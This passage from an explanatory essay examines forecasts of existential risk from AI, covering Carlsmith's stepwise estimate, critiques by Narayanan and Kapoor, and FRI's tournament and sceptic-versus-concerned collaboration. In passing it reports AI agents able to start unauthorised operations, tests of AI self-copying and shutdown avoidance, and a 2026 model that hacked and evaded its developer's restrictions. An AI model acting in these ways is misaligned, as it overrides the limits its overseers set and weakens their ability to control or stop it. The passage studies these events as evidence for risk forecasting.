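| 10% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 1.3% | 5.1% | 10% |
| 80% | 2.6% | 10% | 21% |

Nobody has data that would rule out any of these inputs. The highest result is 64 times the lowest, even though every cell uses Carlsmith's other four estimates. Reviewers of his report disagreed even more. The philosopher David Thorstad put the overall probability at 0.00002 per cent, and Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, put it above 77 per cent.

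One of Soares's objections is to the method. Breaking a story into many steps tends to produce a low probability, because people rarely put a step close to 100 per cent and often forget how much the earlier steps should change their view of the later ones. For example, if AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, that would be a sign that people were bad at controlling them. But a disaster that large might also frighten governments into acting, so forgetting the earlier steps could instead make the estimate too high.

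Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. The calculation is still useful because it shows where people disagree. Someone who accepts every step but the third can argue about how hard it is to build safe systems, rather than about whether 5 per cent sounds right.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in July 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters have no record of past cases to work from, as insurers do for car crashes, and no theory like the physics that astronomers use for asteroid impacts. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing it as a percentage makes it look more scientific than it is.

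Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that forecasters who do well on ordinary questions will also do well on very rare events. Forecasters can test their 30 per cent forecasts by making many of them and counting how often the events happen. They can't do this for the end of civilisation. Even if there is no AI catastrophe by 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' estimate of 2.13 per cent over the experts' 12 per cent by only 1.1 to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

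An experiment that FRI ran alongside the tournament supports their doubts. When members of the public gave the chance of extinction caused by AI as a percentage, their median was 2 per cent. When others answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of rare events such as being killed by lightning, the median was about 1 in 30 million. Experts are probably less easily swayed, but they may still be affected. Tournament participants saw seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5 per cent.

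Defenders of the numbers reply that every decision implies a probability anyway. In the earlier example of a collapse costing $100 trillion, a government that refuses to spend $10 billion a year on a precaution is acting as if the precaution would cut the yearly risk by less than 1 in 10,000. Refusing to name a figure only makes that assumption harder to challenge.

The reply is correct as far as it goes, but a decision reveals only whether somebody judged a precaution worth taking. The government in the example might believe that the risk is tiny, that the precaution would fail or that the money would save more lives in hospitals. Having to decide also doesn't make anybody's estimate accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, and a defender of probabilities can agree with much of this. Better security for AI companies is worth paying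 for whether the risk is 1 per cent or 10 per cent. The dispute matters most for expensive measures, such as a long halt to AI development, which might be justified only if the higher estimates were right.

Narayanan doesn't object to forecasting in general. He co-wrote Murphy and colleagues' paper on FRI's expert panel, whose members make predictions that people can check within a few years. The median expert, for instance, expects AI to use 7 per cent of US electricity by 2030. It will be obvious if that forecast is wrong, but people may never be able to tell whether a forecast of extinction was.

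### How the tournament's forecasters did on AI progress

By 2025, some of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared the forecasts with the outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress.

| AI result | Probability experts gave it | Probability superforecasters gave it |
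|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

This is weaker evidence than it seems for trusting the experts on AI risk too, because there were only four such questions and all of them measured ability, not harm. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risks.

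The forecasting errors still matter for anyone whose low estimate depended on slow progress. The 2026 expert panel thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if progress is rapid than if it is slow. A superforecaster who shares that view, and who had expected AI to win the Olympiad gold medal in 2035, should have become more worried since 2022, but the errors give no reason for more worry to a superforecaster who thinks capable AI will be easy to control.

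### An attempt to settle the disagreement

For eight weeks in April and May 2023, FRI brought together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned people to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the method, which psychologists call adversarial collaboration. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the chance of extinction caused by AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. FRI chose people who disagreed strongly, so the two medians show how far apart thoughtful people can be but do not represent expert opinion in general.

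Participants debated online, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On the calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which here meant questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change somebody's estimate of the risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
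|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

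The project's definition of existential catastrophe excludes nearly every collapse. It requires extinction, or else a world economy below $1 trillion a year or a population below one million for at least a million years. The worst nuclear winter in Xia and colleagues' study, which leaves 1.3 billion survivors, would not meet the definition unless their descendants failed to recover. A permanent takeover by AI would not meet it either if enough people stayed alive and the economy kept growing.

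The question about 60 per cent of humanity is closer to the subject of collapse. The two groups' estimates there were 32 and 1 per cent, a ratio of 32, down from more than 160. Part of the original gap therefore came from doubts, shared by RAND's researchers, about whether anything could kill the last survivors. But the groups still disagree widely about the probability of a disaster that would almost certainly bring civilisation down.

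Misunderstanding explains little of the gap, because each side could summarise the other's best arguments. Both expected very capable AI this century. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that a long chain of reasoning without real examples is a poor basis for a forecast. The concerned group started from the fact that humans, a more intelligent species, had driven many large mammals to extinction. Six of its members lowered their estimates during the project, but three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI risk, not because of anything the sceptics had told them.

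### The questions that would move each side

Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much each crux mattered with a quantity they call the value of information. If C is the event in the crux and p is a person's present estimate of the risk, it is

VOI = P(C) × D(p if C happens, p) + P(not C) × D(p if C does not happen, p)

where D measures how far the new estimate is from the old one. (It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).) A question scores highly only if the answer is uncertain and would make a large difference. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20 per cent and sees a 35 per cent chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happened she would raise her estimate to 28 per cent, and otherwise she would lower it to 15.7 per cent. This was about as informative as the concerned group's best questions, yet it would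 supply only 2 per cent of what Alice would learn from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe was coming.

The most informative question to be settled by 2030, for both sides, was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would watch other superforecasters, and the concerned group five well-known AI alignment researchers. Such a change could be good evidence, since those people would presumably have learned something, but it could also spread a shared mistake.

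The table shows the most informative questions and two that later events have made outdated. Each risk figure is a group's median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the answer is yes.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of yes: concerned, sceptics | Risk if yes: concerned, sceptics | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world | 25%, 1% | 25%, 1% | Apparently not met in early 2026 |
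| Three of the five alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20%, 3% | 6%, 0.1% | Open |
| Two of the US, China, the EU and Russia are formally at war for a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 0.2% | No such war |
| The median superforecaster from the tournament puts the risk at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 1% | New survey due in 2030 |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40%, 20% | 25%, 0.75% | New survey due in 2030 |
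| Developers disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30%, 5% | 30%, 0.2% | Arguably met in July 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem, an open Hilbert problem or the Collatz conjecture | 10%, 20% | 20%, 0.12% | Met in November 2026 |

Learning whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had found any by 2030 would do most to bring the groups together. On average, it would narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each group, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that change would come from the concerned group becoming less worried if METR found nothing. If METR did find dangerous abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, but the sceptics thought this very unlikely. Some of the concerned group would find such a result mildly reassuring, because it would show that testers had caught the problem in time.

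METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside four leading companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations, but could not make them hard to shut down. That falls short of the third ability in the question. METR expected such operations to become considerably harder to stop within months, so this conclusion may no longer hold by 2030.

In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Millennium Prize problem and one of Hilbert's problems. In 2023 the concerned group gave a result of this kind a 10 per cent chance by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 20 per cent. Yet by their own forecasts, it should hardly change their view of the risk. The median sceptic expected to put the risk at 0.12 per cent with such a proof and 0.10 per cent without one. The median concerned participant expected to put it at 20 per cent with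 one and about 24 per cent without. Both groups already expected AI to become very capable, and disagreed about what it would do and whether people could stop it.

The break-ins of summer 2026 are closer to that argument. The question about disabling a system lists hacking and evading a developer's restrictions as signs of power-seeking, and OpenAI locked away a model that had done both. The question's judges would have to decide whether this counts as disabling it. If it does, the median estimate would rise to 30 per cent among concerned participants and double to 0.2 per cent among sceptics, widening the gap in percentage points.

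People do not always react to events as they predicted. The best evidence on whether views have changed since comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question about AI's effect on society by 2040 that they had answered nine months earlier. On a ten-point scale, where 8 stands for a technology as important as electricity, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. They now expect AI to matter more, but the scale includes good effects as well as bad. About 70 per cent of the superforecasters still thought AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the summer's break-ins became public.
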